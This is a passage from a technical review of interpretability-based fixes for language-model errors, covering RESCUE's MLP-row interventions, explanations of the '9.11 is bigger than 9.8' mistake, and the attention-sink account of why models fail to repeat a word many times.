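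The first of two tests for effects outside the template used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With the top 20 parenthesis heads amplified, CodeLlama-7b solved 49 problems instead of 50, Pythia-6.9b 18 instead of 17, and Llama2-7b 28 instead of 19. Llama2's nine extra solutions may not reflect better bracket handling in real code, because HumanEval doesn't count bracket errors separately, and a net gain of nine could be chance if the fix repaired, say, 15 problems and broke six.

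The second was arithmetic with two numbers. The team ranked the heads again using arithmetic prompts, so the experiment tests whether the method of ranking and amplifying heads transfers, rather than the fix itself. The table shows percent accuracy before and after amplifying the top 30 heads.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 17.5 → 17.5 | 19.7 → 23.7 |
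| Pythia-6.9b | 25.4 → 31.7 | 0 → 2.5 | 14.4 → 34.7 | 19.9 → 34.8 |
| Llama3-8b | 82.3 → 84.3 | 87.9 → 88.0 | 74.1 → 80.1 | 78.2 → 79.9 |

The largest gain, about 20 points for Pythia on multiplication, removed roughly 24% of its errors. GPT-2 XL didn't improve on three of the four operations. That would make sense if it has no heads that can add or subtract, since amplification can only strengthen an answer that is already present. So a correct answer that is present but too weak probably doesn't fully explain most arithmetic errors.

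### Removing heads that promote the wrong answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the faulty half of the explanation better in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*. On problems that need more reasoning steps than models usually see in training, such as multiplying longer numbers, they looked for heads that push the model towards the wrong token where its reasoning first goes wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing any one of four such heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6 on the source errors.

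The team then drew 100 new errors and 300 new correct predictions for each of two tasks. Removing a single head still repaired errors effectively and left the correct predictions largely unchanged. Of the 15 heads that contributed most to the repaired answers, 14 were also among the top 15 for answers that had been right from the start. There would be no reason to expect this overlap if removing the head merely disturbed the model enough to move it off the wrong token.

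No single head fixes every error, so Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose which of eight to ten candidate heads to remove each time the main model seems uncertain. They trained this selector on errors from five tasks and tested it on those and two new ones. Across four models, accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 points on the five training tasks and 4.2 points on the two new ones. Most of the gain carried over, but it was small to begin with, and Llama3-8B lost a point on one of the new tasks. This is a weaker test of the explanation than a fixed intervention would be, because the selector can learn from examples which head to remove even if no one knows why removing it helps.

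Held-out cases can also be enough to expose a failure. *ChainSearch* (2026) steered attention heads along directions associated with correct reasoning and chose the settings on separate validation problems. On 256 test problems, the configuration that fixed the most answers fixed five and broke four. Another fixed three and broke seven. A direction can evidently distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning even when steering along it doesn't control the reasoning.

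### Switching off rows in the MLPs

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of rewording. They tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on school math problems based on GSM8K, a standard collection. For each model, they picked five recurring errors, such as miscalculating an average after dropping the lowest score. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned an example of each error into 100 problems with the same sequence of calculations but different names, numbers and settings.

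RESCUE then searches for parts of the model to switch off. An MLP multiplies its input by large matrices, and each row of a matrix produces one number. RESCUE attaches a switch to every row while leaving the model's weights untouched, and sets the switches in three stages:

1. It adjusts the switches to make corrected solutions more likely, with a penalty for making the model's existing correct solutions less likely.
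2. It lets the partly switched-off model write four solutions to each problem, scores them for the final answer and the reasoning, and adjusts the switches to favor the better ones. This is reinforcement learning, applied to the switches instead of the weights.
3. It switches rows back on, group by group, wherever this doesn't reduce accuracy.

The rows that remain off form what Liu and colleagues call the error circuit. For these errors, it contained 0.26% to 0.74% of all MLP rows.

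To test rewording, they had Gemini rewrite every problem with a new sentence structure and narrative order but the same names, numbers and answer. They switched off the same rows as before, without further adjustment. The table gives accuracy before and after the fix, and the net share of errors the fix removed.

| Model | Error | Original wording | New wording | Errors removed, original | Errors removed, new |
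|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Misleading premise | 2 → 93% | 28 → 42% | 93% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | State tracking | 1 → 91% | 17 → 25% | 91% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | Dropped-lowest average | 4 → 94% | 3 → 16% | 94% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | Declining groups | 2 → 76% | 1 → 18% | 76% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | Multiplied increments | 0 → 91% | 0 → 23% | 91% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gap to a target | 1 → 95% | 25 → 60% | 95% | 47% |
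| Llama-3.1-8B | Scale conversion | 36 → 92% | 35 → 53% | 88% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Percentage risk | 6 → 95% | 26 → 92% | 95% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unit price and total | 31 → 95% | 42 → 94% | 93% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fees and change | 24 → 94% | 15 → 75% | 92% | 71% |

On the new wordings, the average gain fell from about 87 to 15.0 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and from about 75 to 46.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures slightly misstate the drop because both models made fewer errors on the new wordings even without the fix, so there were fewer to repair. The fix removed 88.8% of Qwen's errors on the original wording and 16.6% on the new wordings, compared with 92.8% and 64.7% for Llama. The generalization ratios are about 0.19 for Qwen and 0.70 for Llama.

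Accuracy rose on the new wordings in all ten cases, so the fixes carry over at least partly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the rows capture more than the wording of a template, which seems right for Llama's percentage and price problems. For Qwen, most of the effect disappeared even though the reworded problems used the same sums and numbers, and included problems that RESCUE had already trained on in their original form. The simplest reading is that the Qwen rows mainly affect how the model handles a particular wording.

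### How much of the drop comes from wording?

Overfitting to the training problems might also explain part of the drop. The accuracy on the original wording covers all 100 problems, and RESCUE used 80 of these for training. If it overfitted to those 80, accuracy on the other 20 could be much lower than the figure in the table.

The published totals set a minimum for accuracy on the unseen problems. If 93 of 100 answers are right, at least 13 of the 20 answers to unseen problems must be right. The same calculation for each error gives a minimum average accuracy of 49% for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Qwen averaged 24.8% on the new wordings, so the change in wording must have lowered its accuracy. Llama averaged 74.8%, which is above its minimum, so its entire average drop could have come from overfitting to the training problems.

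Liu and colleagues also ran the whole search again on the reworded versions of two errors per model. Accuracy rose to between 94% and 96%. For Qwen's state-tracking error, the old rows had achieved 25% and the new ones achieved 95%. Perhaps each wording produces the error through different rows. Or perhaps many different sets of rows can suppress the same error, and the search finds one that suits whatever wording it gets. The second possibility would be worse for the explanation, since the rows would then say more about the search than about the bug. ("Switch these off and the answers improve" would still be true of them.)

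However, the search's success depends on which rows it starts from, at least for the original wording. As a control, the team applied the same training to ten random selections of the same number of rows. On the four errors they tried, random starts averaged between 0% and 13.5% accuracy, and the best single result was 30%, compared with 90–95% for RESCUE. The team didn't make this comparison on the new wordings, where it is needed more, because a gain of 8 or 13 points on Qwen is small enough that random rows might produce a good part of it.

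Even where the fix carries over, it is evidence for little more than the error's location. RESCUE defines the error circuit as a small set of rows whose removal corrects the errors and preserves correct answers. Nobody proposes what these rows compute, so the account gives no reason to expect that the percentage fix would still work after rewording but the state-tracking fix would not. The method can therefore overfit in the same way as the automated program repair tools.

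### From switched-off rows to fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the rows they located. They collected a mixture of GSM8K failures, located one set of rows for all of them, and trained those rows on corrected solutions. They compared the result with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model, which they applied without locating anything first. The table shows accuracy on public test problems that neither method trained on.

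| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | Rows switched off | Rows fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 80% | 84% | 91% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73% | 76% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, medical questions | 59% | not given | 60% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 59% | not given | 59% | 57% |

On GSM8K, switching the rows off removed 20% of Qwen's errors and 11% of Llama's. This tests the location more cleanly than fine-tuning does, because it involves no further training. Fine-tuning the rows removed 55% of Qwen's errors, but LoRA removed 40% without any localization, so much of the gain over switching the rows off probably comes from training on corrected solutions. LoRA seriously damaged Llama, but fine-tuning only the rows did not.

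Accuracy on a repair set can be misleading, as results on the medical question set MedMCQA show. Fine-tuning the located rows raised accuracy on the repair sets of collected failures from 3% to 78.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 81% for Llama, compared with about 65% for LoRA. But accuracy on the public test questions rose by only one point for Qwen and not at all for Llama. The repair sets included the questions used for training, and the models seem to have learned those answers without getting better at medicine.

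Repairs accumulated when the team fixed the five math errors one after another in the same model. Average accuracy across all five reached 90.8% for Qwen and 92.6% for Llama, and accuracy on an already repaired error never fell by more than eight points. The average rose steadily with each repair. If the errors shared a cause, the first repair should have fixed some of the others too, so they probably need largely separate fixes. The repairs mostly preserved other abilities. Across 20 repair settings, average performance on eight unrelated benchmarks stayed at 99.4% of its original level, although Llama's score on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, dropped from 48% to 42% after the five successive repairs.

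### Why a new wording can defeat a fix

A model may use different components for different wordings. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced circuits separately for 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 Small has to choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. In one case, the team patched in a circuit from another sentence to encourage a plural verb, but this made the singular more likely. They conclude that nobody can reliably predict how adjusting a circuit will affect the model's behavior on unseen templates.

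Even the same head may carry a different signal when the wording changes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares two orders of names in sentences where GPT-2 Small must work out who receives something. One head behaved almost identically in both. Another had the same general role of supplying the name, but some of its signals pointed in partly opposite directions. A steering vector taken from one version could therefore push the model in the wrong direction on the other, even though the explanation had the right head and role. Rescaling the head's own output, as RASTEER does, would avoid this problem.

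Other results are more encouraging. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that, in models that rate texts, rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of texts does. In one case, the circuits for two wordings shared 74.9% of their connections, compared with less than 5% for random circuits. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), interventions on a circuit for verb agreement carried over between most sentence templates. An adverb before the verb disrupted the transfer, and activations from the simplest template didn't work in the others, although activations from the others worked in the simplest. This is a reason to derive fixes from complicated cases where possible.

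These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the prompts were reworded to different degrees. The rating prompts changed only from "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to a request to rate acceptability from 1 to 5, while RESCUE's rewrites changed the structure of the entire problem. A claim that a fix survives rewording means little unless researchers specify how much the wording changed.

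Component size may also affect how well fixes carry over. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons, across six tasks and five models. The larger components were consistent within a task but not specific to it, since removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own. Neurons were more specific but far less consistent. RESCUE's rows are about as fine-grained as neurons, which fits their poor transfer on Qwen. By the same logic, RASTEER's heads should transfer better to new wordings, but testing on one template can't confirm this.

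A fix can also fail on new wordings simply because it is too weak. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired code models that kept using outdated versions of library functions. Their method, ASTRA, changes the vectors that a small share of MLP neurons add to the residual stream. It calculates the change from a description of the new function and a correct solution. The repaired model is then tested on the same programming task in different words, without the description. The average success rate rose from 20.1% to 66.7%. On a subset of tasks, a further, unfamiliar phrasing raised the repaired models' success rate from 64.7% to 70.9%, although it lowered the unrepaired models' rate.

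Fitting the change to four wordings of the source prompt instead of one raised the success rate by 6.5 points. The safety margin mattered far more. ASTRA normally makes the right token lead by five logits on the source prompts, and the success rate fell by 31.4 points when Gu and colleagues reduced that lead to one. A repair that barely works on the source prompts may therefore fail when the wording changes slightly, even if it is in the right place.

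However, ASTRA's robustness is poor evidence about the cause of the bug. The neurons ranked highest as sources of the failure were mostly different from those best placed to carry the repair, with only 15–20% of the combined set appearing in both groups. ASTRA also calculates a new change for every task, so its results show transfer to new wordings of a case it has already seen, but not to new cases.

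Sometimes the wording itself triggers the bug. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) treats a well-known error in comparing decimals as dependent on the prompt's format, and *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studies problems that a model fails only after someone rephrases them without changing their meaning. Steering with the average difference between the internal states for original and rephrased problems recovered 12.2% of these failures in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Fine-tuning only three early layers of Llama-3 recovered 11.3%. Rewriting an MLP matrix in Qwen made results slightly worse and mostly produced malformed answers.

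## Which explanation of the "9.11 is bigger than 9.8" error gives a fix that generalizes?

Some language models answer 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Two explanations of this error have led to fixes, both for versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Silencing neurons that respond to Bible verses removed nearly half of the errors across 1,280 comparisons. Copying attention from a prompt that produces the right answer fixed one pair of numbers but failed on the only other pair that needed fixing. The first fix therefore generalizes better, but the explanation behind it could still be wrong.

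*Number Cookbook* (2024), a benchmark of basic number skills, cites the belief that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 as a surprising mistake for models that can solve high-school mathematics. It is less clear whether the newest models still make it. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) describes the error as common in leading models but reports no test of that pair. Ni did use tasks from *Number Cookbook* to test GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on comparing decimals of increasing length. Claude stayed accurate at much greater lengths than the other two, so it probably has little trouble with a pair as short as 9.8 and 9.11.

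### Neurons for Bible verses and dates

In October 2024, Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, used the error to demonstrate an interface called Monitor. Monitor shows which MLP neurons are active on a prompt and groups them by what they usually respond to. On this question, Monitor found groups of neurons for Bible verses and for dates, including the September 11 attacks. This suggests that neurons representing the numbers as verses or dates may push the model towards 9.11, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8.

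Transluce's write-up, *Monitor*, tests this by silencing the same neurons in all 1,280 comparisons. The last column of the table gives the net share of the original errors that disappeared.

| Neurons silenced | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | |
| Random neurons | 54–57% | −2 to 4% |
| 500 Bible-verse neurons | 76% | 47% |
| Combined set | 77% or 79% | 49% or 53% |

(The write-up's text and table disagree about the combined set.) The 500 neurons are only about 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons, and a 21-point gain is far too large to be sampling noise. The test is also much broader than repairing a single question, because one fixed intervention had to work for many different numbers.

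Transluce raised two doubts about its own result. The first is that it found the concepts using the same examples it evaluated on, so the 1,280 comparisons aren't properly held out. This is probably the smaller problem, because choosing a broad concept such as Bible verses leaves less room for overfitting than choosing 500 neurons one by one.

The second doubt is that silencing the neurons may help only because it reduces irrelevant activity, whether or not that activity favored 9.11. Silencing random neurons doesn't rule this out, since most of them probably do little on these prompts. A better control would be to silence 500 neurons that are just as active on the numbers but represent something unrelated to which number is larger.

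A reader's comment on Transluce's launch announcement slightly supports the second doubt. The reader asked Llama how many r's are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" can mean rupees. After the reader suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. But thinking about rupees wouldn't explain why the model answered zero, so these neurons seem more like a distraction than the source of that particular answer. This is only one question, and the reader had to find a new set of neurons for it, so the method carried over rather than the original fix.

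*Monitor* doesn't compare the intervention with fine-tuning or a better prompt, and it doesn't measure whether the intervention harms other abilities. Measuring this would be an informative test of the explanation. If these neurons put verses in order, silencing them should make the model worse at judging which of two verses comes later.

### Copying attention from a prompt that works

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, by Gustavo Sandoval of New York University, starts from a different observation: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the error only with some prompt formats. The model answers 9.11 when the question starts with "Q:" and ends with "A:", but answers correctly when the same question simply ends with "Answer:".

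The verse explanation doesn't easily account for this, because both prompts contain the same numbers. Sandoval compared ten neurons that respond to "9.11" in the simple format, which works, and in the model's chat format, which usually fails. No neuron's activation differed by more than 0.12, and the most active one went from 1.68 to 1.80. Ten neurons are too few to show what Transluce's 500 do, but the verse explanation is incomplete without a reason why those 500 would cause the error in one format and not the other.

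Sandoval then tried copying internal values from the working prompt into the failing one. Copying a whole layer's output made the model produce gibberish, such as repeated fragments of code. Copying only the attention output fixed the error at layer 10 but not at layers 9 or 11. Copying from the failing prompt into the working one caused the error. For this pair of numbers, layer 10's attention appears to carry whatever makes one format work and the other fail.

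The paper reports that the repair succeeded in 1,000 of 1,000 runs and gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. But Sandoval used the same prompt for every run, fixed the random seed, and set the temperature to 0, at which the model always chooses the highest-scoring token. Every run should therefore give the same answer, so 1,000 runs provide no more evidence than one. The exact 95% interval for one success in one independent trial is 2.5% to 100%.

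Some of the other error rates are hard to reconcile with this setup. The paper reports an error rate of 95% for the chat format in one place and 100% in another, although repeated runs at temperature 0 should produce either 0% or 100%. An appendix comparing six models with ten runs each includes rates of 85% and 25%, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

The repair also needs a correct run to copy from. To fix the answer for 9.8 and 9.11, someone first has to ask the model about the same numbers in the format that works, which already gives them the answer. As a practical fix, the repair can't do better than using that format.

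The copied values might help the model compare numbers, or they might just carry the answer. It is unclear exactly what Sandoval copied, because the main text describes the output of the attention heads, while the appendix describes the attention weights. The weights determine which words a head reads from, and the output is the information it passes on, so the output could carry an answer much more easily. The appendix also describes matching the two prompts by token position. The failing prompt has an extra "Q:" at the start, so the same position holds different words in each prompt, and it isn't obvious why copying between them should work so cleanly.

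### Five pairs of numbers

Sandoval tested whether the result generalizes on five pairs of numbers:

| Pair | Simple format | Q&A format | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | 100% |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | 0% |

The table shows the bug in only two of the five pairs, and the intervention repaired one of them, 9.8 and 9.11. Sandoval derived the fix from that pair, so the fix failed on the only held-out pair that showed the bug. Yet the paper says that the bug appears in 80% of the pairs and that the intervention works whenever it appears, and an appendix counts four of the five pairs as successes. The 80% figure seems to include the three pairs that the model already got right.

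Sandoval could have tested whether the fix does any harm by copying attention into those three pairs and checking that the answers stayed correct, but the table includes no such result.

Judging by the table, the fix may have failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because the model's answer in the simple format was unclear, which left no clearly correct run to copy from. This explanation is simpler than Sandoval's, which suggests that the model tokenizes two-digit numbers differently. Sandoval's explanation is also unlikely, because Llama 3's tokenizer has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999 (Levy and Geva, 2025, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*). Llama 3.1 uses the same tokenizer, so "10" takes one token, just as "9" does.

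The table is also a problem for simpler explanations of the error. If the model read the digits after the point as whole numbers, it would get all five pairs wrong, since 12 is more than 7, 85 is more than 9, and 25 is more than 4. Reading the numbers as Bible verses would lead to the same five errors. The model made only two errors in the format that is supposed to fail. Either something weakens these misreadings for some numbers or neither is the whole cause.

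### The claim about even-numbered heads

Sandoval claims that layer 10's even-numbered attention heads compare numbers and its odd-numbered heads don't. According to the paper, copying any eight of the 16 even heads repairs the error, copying seven or fewer always fails, and no combination of odd heads works.

This would be very surprising, because a head's number is only a label. Swapping the even and odd heads in a layer, along with their weights, would not change the model's behavior, so there is no obvious reason why training would favor even numbers. If 16 number-comparing heads were randomly distributed among 32 positions, the chance that all of them would be even is about 1 in 600 million.

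A claim this unlikely needs strong evidence, but the paper's evidence is inconsistent. Sandoval reports testing every combination of one to 16 heads within each group, with 50 trials per combination, which is about 6.6 million trials across 131,070 combinations. Finishing them in the reported computing time of four to five hours would require more than 360 trials per second, and elsewhere the paper gives the total as "n > 3000". The introduction also says the repair needs all 32 heads and no smaller set has even partial success. A figure caption gives each even head a 100% success rate on its own, while a table gives single heads 0%.

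The proposed reason for the eight-head threshold doesn't work either. The paper says that a correct comparison requires five particular sparse autoencoder features and that each even head contributes to two or three of them. Any eight even heads supposedly cover all five features, while seven are guaranteed to cover only four. If that's true of eight heads, no feature can be missing from more than seven. A set of seven can then miss a feature only if those seven are the only even heads that don't contribute to it. This can happen for at most one set per feature, or five sets in total, but the paper says that all 11,440 possible sets of seven fail.

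The paper rejects an explanation based on signal strength. This counts against a simpler account of the threshold, in which each even head pushes the model towards 9.8 by the same amount and eight pushes are just enough. It would also be odd for 16 heads to have equal effects.

Work on other models gives the claim little support. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that six models use to answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" In the four Qwen models, the heads that mattered most for the final answer were all odd-numbered: heads 5 and 7 in one model, 1 and 11 in another, and 5 in each of the other two. The leading candidates in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B were even-numbered, but Llama's was in layer 15 instead of layer 10. The study used whole numbers and mostly different models, so its results don't directly contradict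 Sandoval's, but they count against Sandoval's broader suggestion that transformers organize their heads by odd and even numbers.

No independent replication of the study seems to exist. The paper links to its code, but the links to its saved activations and demo still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* reports a 60% improvement in accuracy with no effect on overall performance. In the paper, however, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace for the repair to work, and the paper reports no test of overall performance. The even-head claim is best set aside until someone reproduces it. The weaker claim, that layer 10's attention matters for this one pair, is plausible but also needs replication.

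### How the model represents numbers

Both fixes leave open how the model compares numbers when nothing goes wrong. Levy and Geva studied whole numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and found that the models represent them digit by digit. They trained probes, which are simple predictors that read information from a model's internal state, to place each digit t on a circle:

digit t → (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

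On numbers not in their training data, the probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. Reading the whole number as a single value worked less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses these digits by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half of them. Shifting the number along a straight line of values gave the exact result less than 1% of the time. The digits therefore have some causal role, but this way of editing them is too unreliable to serve as a fix.

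Sandoval treats digit-by-digit representation as a likely reason for the decimal error. But comparing 9.8 and 9.11 digit by digit gives the right answer if the digits are lined up properly, because the 9s are equal and 8 is more than 1. Something else must go wrong to produce the error, such as lining up the digits after the point as if they belonged to whole numbers. Levy and Geva didn't test decimals, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

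Ni blames the tokenizer for this further step. In Ni's account, the tokenizer splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and the model then compares 11 with 9 (or 8) as whole numbers. This is a reasonable guess, but Ni doesn't test it inside a model, and it has the same trouble with Sandoval's five pairs as any explanation based on whole numbers. Larger models sometimes misplace digits in other tasks. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), errors in carrying or lining up digits accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes in adding long numbers, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

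Models also seem to represent roughly how large a number is. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, read the sizes of numbers from Mistral-7B with a median error of about 2.3% on simple prompts. But across the models they studied, comparing two such readings was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. Since 9.8 is only 7.6% larger than 9.11, this rough representation may not be enough to tell which is larger.

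Alternatively, the model may compute the right answer but fail to output it. Yuchi and colleagues found this gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that mix notations, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A probe could read the right answer from the model's internal state 94.8% of the time, but the model gave it only 55.1% of the time. Training the model to answer such questions raised its accuracy to 96.4%. Also training the internal states so that a probe could read the comparison more easily raised accuracy further in six of the seven models tested, but lowered Llama's slightly, to 95.8%.

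The same models compared numbers in matching notation perfectly. Randomly chosen numbers rarely share a whole part, as 9.8 and 9.11 do, which may explain why the 9.11 error didn't show up. Nobody has reported whether a probe can find the right answer inside Llama when it wrongly answers that 9.11 is bigger.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different fix, and researchers have tested only some of them on this error.

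| Explanation | Fix it predicts | Evidence on this error |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons for verses and dates favor 9.11 | Silencing them | Removed about half the errors in 1,280 comparisons |
| Layer 10's attention goes wrong in some formats | Copying it from a working format | Repaired one of two failing pairs |
| The model lines up decimals like whole numbers | Correcting the alignment inside the model | None |
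| The model finds the right answer but doesn't give it | Strengthening the internal signal for the right answer | None |

Writing 9.8 as 9.80 doesn't distinguish the third explanation from the verse explanation. Both predict an improvement, the third because 80 is more than 11, and the verse explanation because verse 9:80 would come after verse 9:11.

A better test would use pairs for which the explanations predict different results. For example, 9.76 can't be a date or a real Bible verse, but a model that read the decimals as whole numbers would still rank it above 9.8. A team could collect many pairs that the model gets wrong, some like 9.8 and 9.11 and others like 9.8 and 9.76, and present each pair in both orders. It would then silence verse neurons selected using other pairs. If those neurons cause the error by putting verses in order, silencing them should mainly repair the first group.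 If it repairs both groups equally, reduced distraction is the more likely reason. If the model hardly ever fails on pairs like 9.8 and 9.76, that would favor the verse explanation over the whole-number one.

To test the attention explanation, the team could try to repair "9.8 or 9.11", where the right answer comes first, by copying layer 10's attention from correct runs about different numbers. One run could use "3.4 or 3.25", where the right answer also comes first, and another "7.85 or 7.9", where it comes second. If the copied attention helps the model compare numbers, both repairs should work. If it only makes the model choose the first number, only the one from "3.4 or 3.25" should work. If neither works, the original repair probably depended on copying attention from a run about 9.8 and 9.11.

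The team could also train a probe on pairs that the model answers correctly and apply it to pairs that it gets wrong. If the probe still finds the right answer, the model probably errs in turning its comparison into words, and fixes should target the later layers. If the probe makes the same mistakes as the model, the comparison itself has probably gone wrong. The team would need to test the probe on new pairs in both orders, because a probe that had only learned which position usually holds the larger number could look accurate without reading any comparison.

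## Do fixes reach related errors that the explanation predicts?

Nobody seems to have cleanly shown that a fix reaches the related errors its explanation predicts. In the closest attempt, researchers explained why language models fail to repeat a word many times, and correctly predicted that certain inputs without any repetition would activate the same neurons. But they published no evidence that their fix corrects the model's output on those inputs. In an older case, an edit based on one failed factual question removed about 12% of the errors on related questions.

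This is the most demanding form of the test because researchers must use the explanation to predict an error that no one has seen, and the same fix must then remove that error without further adjustment. If the predicted error never occurs, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, however well the fix works elsewhere. If the error occurs but the fix fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the original and predicted errors may have different causes or the fix may be too weak. Rai and colleagues' arithmetic experiment doesn't qualify because it didn't reuse the parenthesis fix.

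### Why models fail to repeat a word

When a prompt contains hundreds of copies of one word, some language models stop repeating it and produce unrelated text. In 2023, researchers used this failure to extract memorized passages of training data from ChatGPT. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to a normal feature of transformers called the attention sink.

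An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a very large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available.

In LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, the sink forms in two steps:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Heads in this layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. But a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. This gives it a distinctive output.
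2. A few MLP neurons in the second layer respond to that output and add very large values to the token's internal state. Later layers then direct much of their attention to this token.

To find the neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked candidates by how much each adds to the state of the first token, then set the top ones to zero. This shrank both the oversized state of the first token and the states of repeated words, so the same neurons enlarge both.

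A long run of one word activates these neurons because the first layer produces almost the same output for the later copies as for that word alone. The copies then become attention sinks too, and the model's output goes wrong. This took about 450 copies in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a version of Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B.

### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues also prove that repeated words must come to resemble a first token if the run is long enough. Suppose a prompt has k tokens of ordinary text followed by n copies of one token. At the last copy, an attention head produces a weighted average:

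output = w × (average value of the earlier text) + (1 − w) × (value of the repeated token)

Here w is the share of attention that goes to the earlier text. Because attention scores are bounded, w is at most k × c / n, where the constant c depends on the model's weights. As n grows, w approaches zero and the output approaches the value of the repeated token, which is what the head would produce if the prompt contained only that token. For example, if the earlier text has five tokens and the head spreads its attention evenly, 500 copies reduce w to 5/505, or about 1%.

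Information about word order doesn't prevent this, because the models in the study use it to calculate the attention weights but not the values that the head averages. The proof extends the result from one layer to the whole transformer.

We can't use the theorem to predict how many copies a particular model needs, or whether a given word will activate the neurons. In LLaMA-2, repeating some words doesn't create attention sinks. Yona and colleagues conclude that other factors must be involved, so the explanation is incomplete even for the inputs it was meant to cover.

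### The predicted error

If the explanation is right, exact repetition shouldn't be necessary. In LLaMA-2, different heads in the first layer mark different groups of tokens, and for many tokens a single head is enough. A sequence of different tokens from one group should therefore affect that group's head the same way repeating a single token does.

Yona and colleagues built such sequences and found the enlarged internal states they expected, which in their examples were far larger than those of any ordinary token. Someone who knew only that models fail on repeated words would have had little reason to try these inputs, and a filter that blocks repeated words would miss them. The prediction was therefore risky, and a rival explanation, such as the rarity of repetitive text in the training data, would not have led to it.

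However, Yona and colleagues confirm the prediction only for the model's internal states. They show no case in which these inputs make the model produce unrelated text, and they don't report how often this happens. They explain that it is difficult to tell whether a model is leaking training data. That is true, but counting how often the output is unrelated to the prompt is much easier and would have been enough to test the prediction.

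### Holding one neuron at its normal value

According to the explanation, the neurons in the second layer should be highly active only at the first token. The patch enforces this for one of them by copying its value at the second token, which should be normal, to every later position, including generated tokens. The first token keeps its own value, so the useful attention sink survives. Someone who knew only the neuron's location would probably have set it to zero everywhere, which would also have damaged the sink.

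As evidence that the patch works, Yona and colleagues present two before-and-after examples, both with repeated words. They give no repair rate and don't compare the patch with the same change to a random neuron. They say that the patch also works on the predicted inputs, but show no patched output for them.

That result would be useful because the published fix may fail on some of the inputs that the explanation predicted. In the shortest examples of these inputs, the second token already has an enlarged state. If the patched neuron causes this, as the explanation implies, the patch would copy the neuron's abnormal value at that token to the rest of the text. A prompt that begins with ordinary words would avoid this problem.

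The patch did little harm on standard benchmarks. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
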